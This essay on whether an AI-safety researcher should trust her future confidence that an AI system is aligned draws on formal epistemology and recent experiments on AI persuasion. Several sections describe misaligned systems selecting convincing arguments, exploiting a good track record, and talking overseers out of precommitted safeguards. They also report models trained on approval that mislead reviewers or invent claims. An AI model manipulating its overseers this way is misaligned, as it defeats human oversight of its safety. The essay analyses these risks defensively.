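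But suppose a smaller pilot project scores +11 if the system is aligned and −9 if it isn't. At her current credence of 0.4, the researcher would turn it down, since its expected value is −1. Her later self would accept it only at a credence of 0.95. She now gives A an even chance in that case, so leaving the decision to her later self is worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9) = 0.8. She can reasonably leave a decision like this to a later self she wouldn't trust with the full handover.

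### A future self as one adviser among many

The discussion so far applies to any adviser. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that a person's future self has no special authority over her. On this view, what she should believe depends only on her present state of mind, and her beliefs about what she will think later count in the same way as her beliefs about what other people think.

Hedden supports this with a puzzle about personal identity. A machine scans a woman, destroys her body and builds two exact copies of her. She learns beforehand what each copy will believe about quantum mechanics. To decide how much weight to give the copies' opinions, she needs to know what evidence they will have and how well they will judge it. She doesn't need to settle whether she will be one of them, both or neither, which philosophers disagree about.

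Hedden therefore replaces reflection with Expert Deference. Someone is an expert for you if you think that she has all your evidence and more, and that she judges it rationally. Supposing that an expert's credence in a claim is n, yours should be n too. Your future self often qualifies, and so may a forecaster or a past self who saw something you have since forgotten.

One objection is that people seem to owe themselves some consistency. Hedden describes Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. Frank seems irrational, but a conference of physicists with the same range of views does not. Hedden answers that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. The physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, but Frank's evidence hasn't changed, so he must be wrong for most of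 the day. Many philosophers, however, think the same evidence can reasonably support more than one opinion. If they are right, Hedden needs another explanation of Frank's mistake. Hedden suggests that people shouldn't be disposed to abandon their credences for no reason.

Being better informed isn't always enough to make a future view worth deferring to, either. Hedden discusses a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, adapted here to software. A program has a fault in its first module, a fault in its second, or no fault, and an engineer gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. If one module is faulty, she will learn only that the other is sound. If neither is faulty, she will learn that. She won't notice what she has failed to learn, so her credence in a fault, now 2/3, will fall to either 1/2 or 0.

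She can therefore be sure that she will become less confident of a fault. But her confidence will be 1/2 only if there is a fault, so if she supposes that it will be 1/2, she should now be certain of the fault. Deferring to the 1/2 would be a mistake, and so would letting her later self decide. If a repair is worthwhile when confidence in a fault is above 0.6, she would order it today, but her later self never would. Hedden accepts that Expert Deference gives the wrong answer here, but points out that reflection does too, even when it is restricted to later selves who are rational and have lost no evidence.

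Like Qualified Reflection, Expert Deference doesn't cover an adviser who is only probably rational. Distorted Reflection can fill this gap, since its arithmetic is the same for any adviser. The researcher can use this to check whether she is favouring her own future opinion over other people's. Suppose a colleague moves to another laboratory, works beside its AI systems for two years and then writes that she is 95% confident that they are aligned. The researcher would want to know what the colleague had seen, who had shown it to her and whether she owned shares in the laboratory. She should ask the same questions about her own future self if she expects to become 95% confident. An outside reviewer who will see the same results, but who owns no shares and doesn't work with the systems every day, may even be a better expert than her future self. Still, her future self will sign the contract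 unless she arranges otherwise, so she has to plan for that opinion even if she gives it little weight.

### Thinking longer without new data

The researcher's credence may also change because she thinks for longer about what she already knows. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that she has already drawn every conclusion that her data allow. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so someone who obeys the probability rules must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

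Their alternative is a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives credences to mathematical statements and revises them each day while a slower process searches for proofs. They treat the credences as prices. If a statement has a credence of 0.4, traders can pay or accept 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This is weaker than ruling out every Dutch book. A bookie who knows a theorem that the algorithm hasn't worked out can still win some money, but nobody can exploit a simple pattern in its mistakes forever.

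Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's current credence in a statement approximately equals the credence it expects to have later. This is the martingale property again, and it doesn't amount to trust. They imagine a reasoner with credence 0.5 who expects to work out the answer but "react insanely", dropping to 0 if the statement is true and rising to 1 if it is false. The reasoner's expected later credence is still 0.5, even though the credence it ends up with will be as wrong as possible.

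The self-trust theorem for logical inductors rules this out. Roughly, a logical inductor's present credence in a statement is at least p, conditional on its later credence in that statement being above p. Like total trust, the theorem uses a threshold rather than an exact match.

A sharp threshold can fail when statements refer to the inductor itself. One example is the statement "tomorrow the inductor's credence in this statement will be below 0.8". If tomorrow's credence will be above 0.8, the statement is false, so the inductor's current credence in it, conditional on that supposition, should be zero rather than 0.8. The theorem avoids this problem by blurring the threshold, so that a later credence just above p counts only partly as above it.

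The guarantee holds only in the limit, for endless sequences of statements that an efficient algorithm can generate, and the known bounds on how quickly it takes effect are poor. It therefore gives no definite assurance about a single claim on a particular date. The later self must also be the same algorithm, working as designed and learning only from a proof process that it treats as reliable.

The weight a future view deserves also depends on how much feedback the reasoner gets. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that a logical inductor's credences are unbiased in the long run on questions where it learns how earlier ones turned out before answering the next. Without that feedback, even a good reasoner's record can look terrible for a long time. The paper describes statements that are true or false together in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where nobody can predict which way a group will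 go. A credence of 0.5 is right for each statement, but after a huge group turns out to be true, nearly all the statements the reasoner gave 0.5 will have been true. Alignment researchers may also have to work with little feedback.

By the theorems' standard, the researcher should be more confident now if she can already see that two more years of thinking about the same data would make her more confident, and that the thinking would be sound. But the theorems can't establish that her thinking would be sound, because she is not a logical inductor. She also has to choose what to think about, which a logical inductor does not, and she may reach a different conclusion if her colleagues or an AI system choose for her.

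## Persuasion by arguments selected to convince

An AI system that chose which arguments the researcher read could raise her confidence in claim A to 0.95 without lying to her or damaging her memory. Whether she should now discount that future confidence depends on how likely she would be to reach it if claim A were false.

### A magician with a golden tongue

Maher imagines asking a magician called Persi how a fair coin will land. If Persi can control the toss and will answer honestly, you learn the outcome. If he has no idea but is so eloquent that you will believe him anyway, you end up just as certain but have learned nothing about the coin. Your credence in heads now, conditional on his convincing you of heads, should be 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

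Most persuaders are somewhere in between. Suppose you are 90% sure that Persi knows the outcome, and that he will make you certain of whatever he tells you. Briggs calculates that if Persi says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he is guessing correctly and a 5% chance that he is guessing wrongly. Your credence in heads, supposing he makes you certain of it, should therefore be 0.95, and the expected departure D is 0.05.

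In a second version, Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but you will believe him at either speed. A slow "heads" justifies certainty, while a fast one justifies a credence of only 0.5. You are then right to be certain nine times in ten and too confident by 0.5 the tenth time, so the discount D is again 0.05. But in this version you could correct your overconfidence by learning to listen for speed.

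Persi is still worth talking to. Maher returns to the bet that pays $1 if you call the coin correctly and costs $2 if you don't, which you would decline without advice. He treats Persi as right 90% of the time, so talking to Persi and then betting is worth 70 cents on average. Counting lucky guesses, as Briggs does, raises this to 85 cents. The bet breaks even when you are right two times in three, so if lucky guesses count, talking to Persi is worthwhile as long as he has more than a one-in-three chance of knowing. Refusing to bet on his fast answers would raise the average to 90 cents.

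### Persuading someone who knows what you are doing

Persuasion can work even on people who, unlike Persi's listeners, never become too confident. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to be right. The judge initially thinks the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds. The investigation that gets him the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

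The researcher could face the same situation. Suppose a team that wants the handover chooses the test, and she will approve at a credence of 0.8 or more. With a perfect test, she would approve only when the system is aligned, which is 40% of the time. The team instead chooses a test that all aligned systems and one in six misaligned systems pass. The chance of a pass is 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5, and her credence after a pass is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so she approves 50% of the time.

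No test can do better if she updates correctly, because the limit on growth means her credence has at most a 0.4/0.8, or 50%, chance of rising from 0.4 to 0.8. The team reaches that ceiling only if her credence is exactly 0.8 when she approves and exactly zero when she doesn't. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the best designs generally have both features. The listener is certain she is right when she does what the persuader least wants, and she is indifferent between two choices when she is left uncertain.

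A person can satisfy reflection perfectly and still be badly served by whoever chooses her evidence. Reflection holds in both examples. If the researcher supposes that her credence in A will be 0.8, her credence in A on that supposition is 0.8. But the test doesn't help her. Suppose approval scores +1 if the system is aligned and −4 if it isn't, which makes 0.8 the break-even point. A perfect test would be worth 0.4 to her, but the team's test is worth 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4) = 0, the same as refusing approval without any test. The judge doesn't benefit either, since she decides 70% of cases correctly, as she would if she acquitted everyone.

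She can defend herself by committing to a stricter standard. If she announces that she will approve only at 0.95, the team's best test passes only about one in 28 misaligned systems and is worth 0.32 to her. She could also make the decision gradual. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor gains because the judge's decision jumps from acquittal to conviction at a single point. If the researcher gave the system freedom in proportion to her credence, the average amount of freedom would be the same whatever test the team chose, so the team would gain nothing by choosing a weak one.

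All this assumes that the team can't hide or alter results. Suppose it can run its test six times in private, with independent results, and report a single pass. A misaligned system has a 67% chance of passing at least once, so after a reported pass, her credence that the system is aligned should be only 0.5. If she doesn't know about the repeats, her credence will instead rise to 0.8, and she will approve 80% of the time, far above the ceiling.

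If she hears every result and allows for any bias in how the tests were chosen, her chance of reaching 0.95 is at most 42%, so that bias can't explain her original forecast of 80%. Either she expects someone to hide part of the evidence without her correcting for it, or she expects to respond badly to what she hears.

### Two routes to the same confidence

Suppose that either sound testing or persuasion will determine whether she becomes confident, and that which of them it is doesn't depend on whether the system is aligned. Sound testing would make her confident in 90% of cases where the system is aligned and 5% of cases where it is misaligned. Persuasion would make her confident in 95% of cases, whether or not the system is aligned.

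If the chance of persuasion is 0.2, an aligned system makes her confident with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91. A misaligned one does so with probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23. Her credence in A, supposing she becomes confident, should be 0.4 × 0.91 / (0.4 × 0.91 + 0.6 × 0.23), or about 0.73. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Chance that persuasion is the route | Chance that she becomes confident | Credence in A, supposing she does |
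|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Even a fairly small chance of persuasion makes her later confidence much less reliable, because sound testing rarely makes her confident in a misaligned system. When that chance is 0.2, persuasion accounts for over four fifths of her false confidence. Becoming confident also raises her credence that she was persuaded from 0.2 to 0.38. The contract that scores +10 or −30 is worth signing only if her credence in alignment is above 0.75, so once the chance of persuasion passes about 0.17, her later confidence no longer justifies signing it.

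How she becomes confident may also depend on whether the system is aligned. If misaligned systems always try to persuade her and aligned ones never do, she becomes confident in 90% of aligned cases and 95% of misaligned ones. Her credence in A, given that she becomes confident, should then be 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.57), or about 0.39. This is very slightly below her current credence of 0.4, so her future confidence would be weak evidence against A.

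The answer depends mostly on how often misaligned systems persuade her. If a fifth of them do and no aligned system does, the answer is 0.72, almost the same as when a fifth of each kind do. Persuasion by an aligned system changes little, because sound testing would usually have made her confident in that system anyway. Establishing that aligned systems would be honest therefore gives her little protection. The 95% figure for persuasion is an assumption, and experiments on how well AI systems change people's minds are relevant to it.

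### Whether a warning would survive

The researcher could write this calculation down today and reread it in two years if she has been convinced. If she still thinks the chance of persuasion was 0.2 and follows the calculation, she will settle at 0.73 rather than 0.95. Reflection then holds again, because 0.73 is also what she would think now, supposing she will be convinced. If she isn't convinced, she should fall to about 0.07. Each outcome has a probability of about one half, so the two credences average 0.4.

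So if she expects to remember the warning and act on it, she should drop her forecast of an 80% chance that she will end up at 0.95. If she still makes that forecast, she is predicting that she will forget the warning or that somebody will argue her out of heeding it.

Arguing her out of it might not be hard. An AI system could say that she wrote the warning before the laboratory had its present monitoring tools, and that the chance of persuasion was really 0.02. If she accepts this, her credence rises to 0.90. The argument might be correct, but, as with the arguments for A, she has to ask how likely she would be to find it convincing if the system were misaligned and trying to persuade her.

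Abandoning the warning can itself be a bad sign. Suppose a persuader would get her to abandon it half the time, and sound testing never would. If she is convinced and still accepts the warning, persuasion is less likely to be what convinced her, and A deserves a credence of 0.80. If she is convinced and has abandoned it, somebody must have persuaded her, and A deserves only 0.40, even though this later self would be the most confident.

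Good evidence might also lead her to abandon the warning. She can allow for this by deciding now what evidence would justify doing so, and choosing something that a persuader would find hard to supply. For example, she could require outside reviewers to repeat the tests without reading the system's arguments. This would not protect her from a persuader who could convince her of anything, including that the reviewers had met her condition when they hadn't. Against such a persuader, a note to herself would not help much. She would need other people to hold her to her earlier decision, as Ulysses's crew kept him tied to the mast, and the persuader would have to be unable to communicate with them.

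### Choosing from many arguments

Persi defends one claim. An AI system can write thousands of arguments, predict how the researcher will react to each, and show her only the one most likely to convince her. That argument may contain only true statements.

Suppose that a single argument for A, written without regard to how she will react, would convince her with probability 0.2 if A is true and 0.01 if A is false. If somebody shows her one such argument and it convinces her, her credence should rise from 0.4 to 0.93. Now suppose that the system tries out many independent arguments on a good model of her and shows her one that works:

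| Arguments tried | Chance that at least one convinces her if A is true | Chance if A is false | Credence in A after she reads a convincing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

She might read the same words in every row, but the rows differ in how surprising it is that someone found them. The table covers the case where she can judge an argument only by whether it convinces her. If she can check its steps or test one of its predictions, she can learn more.

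Arguments can be selected to convince without any intention to deceive. If developers train a system on reviewers' approval, the training favours whatever reviewers approve of, whether or not it is sound. This was the main objection readers raised to *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 post by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The post proposed that people could build a system good enough to help them find better alignment techniques, instead of having to solve alignment once and for all.

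One reader illustrated the objection with invented numbers. Suppose that 2^200 possible alignment proposals would look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 of those would work. A proposal picked at random from the promising ones then has a 1 in 2^100 chance of working. Further selection for looking promising can't improve those odds, so something else about the system has to make it favour proposals that work.

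A defender of the plan replied that this argument applies equally to people. Most of the documents that a person could write to convince a reviewer would also be wrong, but human research isn't hopeless. The defender was right that counting documents doesn't give the probability that a proposal is wrong, because nobody picks documents at random. The critics answered that people trying to solve a problem make honest mistakes, which are unlikely to be exactly the ones that reviewers would miss. They added that people can examine how they reached their own proposals, whereas an AI system may present a chain of reasoning that played no part in producing its answer.

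The two sides also disagreed about how hard it is to fool a reviewer. The defender conceded that fooling people is easier than doing good work when the review is quick. But he thought that good work soon becomes easier when reviewers take a long time and well-informed critics look for holes. A critic accepted that long reviews help but doubted they help enough. He guessed that 2^300 proposals might survive a quick check during training and 2^150 might survive five years of thought by an expert, which is still vastly more than 2^100.

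They also argued over ciphers. It seems easier to recognise a good cipher than to invent one, which favours the defender. But another critic pointed out that cryptographers first had to discover which attacks to look for. He guessed that designing AES, a standard cipher, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as discovering those attacks. Leike doubted that unaided reviewers could reject every bad proposal, and hoped that AI assistance would help them find the flaws.

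The table suggests a way to combine the two positions. Suppose that a longer review cuts the chance that a given argument for a false claim convinces her from 1% to 0.01%, while good arguments do as well as before. After 100 tries, a convincing argument should then bring her credence to 0.99 instead of 0.51. But after 10,000 tries, it should again bring her only to 0.51. Making her a hundred times harder to fool offsets only a hundredfold increase in attempts. So the defender may be right about careful review and still be wrong about a system that can make enough attempts.

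How strict a review can be depends on the subject. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science, from more conceptual work. He is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical work, because people have a good record of evaluating science. Claim A depends on both kinds. Experiments can show how a system behaves in a test, but predicting from them what it will do unwatched relies partly on argument. An argument selected to convince would be hardest to catch in that step.

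### Refusing to be moved

One response is to stop listening to such arguments, and the blogger Scott Alexander defends a limited form of this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. When he read other eccentric historians, their theories were all convincing but contradicted one another, so he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say and refuses to change his mind, even if a new argument sounds good.

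Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones. The last row of both tables shows this case, where being convinced leaves the researcher at 0.40. But if false arguments convince her even a little less often than true ones, she should still update a little. Alexander applies the policy mainly to fields he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments.

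He also thinks it has a drawback, because only people who don't follow it can discover that something basic is wrong. In a later essay, *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, he describes another drawback, which is that people who won't engage with an argument give nobody else a reason to reject it. As a teenager he was impressed by arguments that Atlantis had existed, and when he looked for the sceptics' answers he mostly found ridicule and appeals to authority.

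The policy can look like dogmatism, and a paradox that Saul Kripke presented in 1972 makes it harder to say what is wrong with dogmatism. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out his reasoning, which in outline runs as follows:

1. You know some claim p.
2. If p is true, any evidence against it points to something false, and so is misleading.
3. You can work this out, so you know that any evidence against p is misleading.
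4. If you accepted such evidence, you would lose a true belief or gain a false one, which you want above all to avoid.
5. You should therefore resolve now not to let any evidence against p influence you.

Each step looks reasonable, but almost nobody thinks that knowing something entitles you to ignore all future evidence against it. The standard reply, from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once you have strong evidence against p, you no longer know p, so you no longer know that the evidence is misleading. But Kripke was asking about resolving in advance, while you still know p, to ignore such evidence.

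In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Beddor answers this with another puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. You know this now, so you can't rationally intend to drink. Similarly, if you know it will be irrational to ignore the evidence when it comes, you can't rationally intend to ignore it.

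The dogmatist's reason for ignoring the evidence is that p is true, and he loses that reason when he gets strong evidence against p. The researcher, by contrast, discounts a convincing argument because of how someone chose it. Hearing the argument doesn't change how it was chosen, so she will still have her reason afterwards and can rationally form the intention now. The exception is an argument that also convinces her to give up that reason, like the one about the monitoring tools.

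A dogmatist who believes p could still try to avoid evidence against it. He might argue that reading a book will either make no difference or lead him to give up a true belief, so he can only lose by reading it. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, replies that the dogmatist should compare reading and not reading on the supposition that reading would make a difference. If the book contains strong evidence against p, p may well be false, and he can no longer assume that reading it would make him give up a true belief.

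Salow's argument assumes that people will respond rationally to what they read and won't lose relevant evidence. He notes that when they expect otherwise, avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic. He also discusses someone who believes a newspaper's report of a football result and then reads a second paper that somebody picked because it contradicts the first. She can reasonably keep her belief, because picking papers this way mostly turns up false reports. Kripke too accepted that a dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational.

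The researcher can check whether she is being dogmatic by asking whether she would discount the same source if it argued the other way. A colleague who says that the system is misaligned, so any argument for its alignment must be a trick, is reasoning just like Kripke's dogmatist. If he would welcome an argument from the same system that it was misaligned, he is objecting to the conclusion rather than to how the system chooses its arguments.

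Even if she discounts arguments for A, she should still take their absence into account. Suppose there is an even chance that persuasion is the route. If nothing has convinced her after two years, her credence should fall from 0.4 to about 0.09, because an aligned system would very probably have convinced her one way or the other.

Whether she should refuse to listen depends on what she would do once convinced. Suppose she will sign the contract whenever she becomes confident. If the chance of persuasion is 0.2, leaving the decision to her later self has an expected value of 0.364 × 10 − 0.138 × 30, or about −0.5, so she would do slightly better to hear nothing and never sign. If the chance is 0.1, the expected value is about +1.1, so she would do better to listen. With no persuasion, the expected value would be 2.7. She could recover part of the difference by refusing only the arguments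 she can't check, as Alexander's careful doctors do when they ignore an exciting study until others have repeated it.

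## What experiments show about persuasion by AI

The calculations about persuasion assumed it would make the researcher confident 95% of the time, whether or not the system was aligned. Experiments now give some idea of how much AI systems can change people's views, and whether they are less persuasive when they argue for something false.

### How far one conversation moves people

The best-known early experiment had encouraging results. In 2024 Thomas Costello and two colleagues asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4 then argued against the theory with some of them, and their belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated the experiment with a newer model. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, but by only 1.4 points among people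 who chatted about an unrelated topic.

AI systems can also change people's political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 language models on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation with a model, which lasted nine minutes on average. A typical conversation moved them 9.4 points out of 100 towards the model's side. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage they had tested would move people 15.9 points, and would move those who disagreed at the start 26.5 points.

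Voters choosing between candidates changed their views less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a trial before the 2024 US presidential election in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for that candidate rose by 2–3 points out of 100, still more than political advertising usually achieves. In a similar trial on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits, perhaps because fewer people had a settled view.

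*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with an AI also made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the conversations' effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with their effects on behaviour. A laboratory that tracks only how confident its staff say they are could therefore miss an AI persuading them to sign a contract.

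The researcher can't judge how well she would resist persuasion by AI from how well she resists persuasive colleagues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. They moved people 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. Professional fundraisers were also less persuasive than AI. They raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by 7 pence, compared with 21 pence for the AI.

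These effects mostly fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o about politics, people kept 36–42% of the change in their opinions, and the voters kept about a third. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So a single conversation this year would probably have little effect on the researcher's credence in two years. But she may talk to AI systems every day until then, and none of these experiments tested the cumulative effect of repeated persuasion over years.

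### What makes a model persuasive

AI models persuade mostly with facts, or what look like facts. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that belief in the conspiracy theory fell by only 3.8 points when the model had to argue without evidence or reasoning, compared with 10.9 points when it could use them.

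They also told some people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, although the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six points. Knowing that an AI system is trying to persuade her may therefore protect the researcher very little.

A model's speed matters because it lets the model make more claims. In the contest with the debaters, the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly human length and speed, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. A laboratory could limit how much an AI system may write to argue that it is safe, so that reviewers have time to check each claim.

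Without such a limit, accuracy falls. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They also ran a small version of the selection process that could produce a convincing argument for claim A. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

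The false claims don't seem to convince people. Telling a model to make things up led it to make more inaccurate claims but did not make it more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 study and the voter trials, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce many claims may run short of good ones.

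But people rarely noticed when claims were inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI systems are less persuasive when they argue for something false. They had 3,996 Americans each talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory the person was unsure of. Almost all of the theories were false. A version of the model without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favor. The ordinary version had similar effects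 in both directions. People also rated the model's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory.

Large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory once it began setting out the facts.

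That instruction would help the researcher but wouldn't be enough. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the model raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the version. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so a reviewer who checked each statement would find little wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers closer to the ones she needs. In the first experiment, 123 students answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. After each conversation, the students learned the right answer. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer, which was right half the time. It changed the student's mind 76% of the time when it argued for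 the right answer and 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

If the researcher were as persuadable as these students, her credence in A should change as follows when an AI system convinces her. The first row repeats the earlier assumption about sound testing.

| What convinces her | Chance if A is true | Chance if A is false | Credence in A, starting from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound testing | 90% | 5% | 0.92 |
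| AI advice, at the students' rates in their first conversation | 81% | 61% | 0.47 |
| AI advice, at the students' rates in their fifth conversation | 76% | 82% | 0.38 |

Neither difference between true and false answers was statistically significant, so the last two rows are rough. The student had also been unsure about the fifth question, which made it easier for the model to win. Still, given these numbers, she has little reason to treat being convinced as evidence.

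A good track record made the students easier to mislead. After being right four times, the model convinced 96% of them of a false answer. That is almost exactly the persuasion rate assumed earlier, though it comes from only 24 students. An AI system that had been right for two years on questions the researcher could check would have a similar advantage when it told her it was aligned.

A model's bad record gave people some protection, but only if they found out about it. After the model had been wrong four times, it still changed 61% of the students' minds. In versions without feedback, people followed an always-wrong model 48% of the time and an always-right model 38% of the time. With feedback, students could tell roughly how often the model was wrong, but not whether it was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them. A researcher who catches an AI system in an error may have the same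 difficulty, and the two explanations have very different implications for claim A.

Corrections can work well when someone knows the truth. After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. In the experiment with the unsafeguarded model, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. To write such a correction for claim A, someone would first have to find out which of the arguments for it were wrong.

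### Training a model to convince

In the experiments on conspiracy theories, the researchers told the models to mislead people. Training can have a similar effect without that instruction. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people approve of. Reviewers had three to ten minutes to check the model's answers to questions about a long text or its solutions to programming problems. After training, the model was no better at the tasks, but reviewers accepted its wrong answers more often. The rate rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

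Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, removed human approval from the training process and rewarded two small models almost entirely for changing a listener's belief. The models played prosecutors in historical London criminal trials and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. Another model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. When the juror started at a probability of 0.1, one of the models raised it by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after. That model also went from inventing about one claim per trial to more than six. After training, both models also invented more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

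As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that they had invented things that were not in the evidence, even when the researchers asked them directly outside the role of prosecutor. This means they were not always lying in the ordinary sense, so asking an AI system whether it believes its own arguments for A would not be a reliable check.

The researchers tried several ways to reduce the problem:

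- Explaining which tactics were acceptable, and training on clean examples first, helped at the start. The models drifted back to bad tactics when the reward still depended only on the juror's belief.
- Subtracting points for bad tactics cut their use by more than half, but the models gained much less persuasiveness from training.
- Combining the penalties with the explanations and with clean examples from a stronger model worked best. It reduced bad tactics by 72% in one model and 61% in the other, with a better balance between honesty and persuasiveness.
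- Training the models to detect invented claims made them nearly perfect at detection but barely changed how often they used bad tactics.

In these experiments, small models tried to persuade another model, which played the juror and also checked the arguments for made-up claims. The penalties were also easier to apply than they would be in alignment research, because a checker could compare a prosecutor's claims with a fixed list of evidence. There is no complete list of evidence about how an AI system will behave when nobody is watching it.

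### Whether reviewers can catch wrong answers

Reviewers with more time and access to outside sources might do better than people in a short chat. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. They saw its answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received advice from GPT-4 on how to check its answer.

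GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The freelancers ended up right 74% of the time without the advice and 73% with it, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. Their research raised their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. When they found nothing that contradicted the answer, many took that as confirmation. "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided," one wrote after a legal question.

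A search that finds no contradiction is evidence for an answer only if it would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Outside experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for checking its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The researcher would face the same problem if she asked an AI system which tests to run on it.

People can also seem to be good at reviewing a chatbot's answers when they are checking very little. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot did better on factual questions than people or the chatbot did alone. People were most accurate when they asked the chatbot nothing. They may have been answering the questions they knew and otherwise accepting whatever the chatbot told them. This strategy works well when the chatbot is usually right, but people using it can't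 catch the chatbot's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves.

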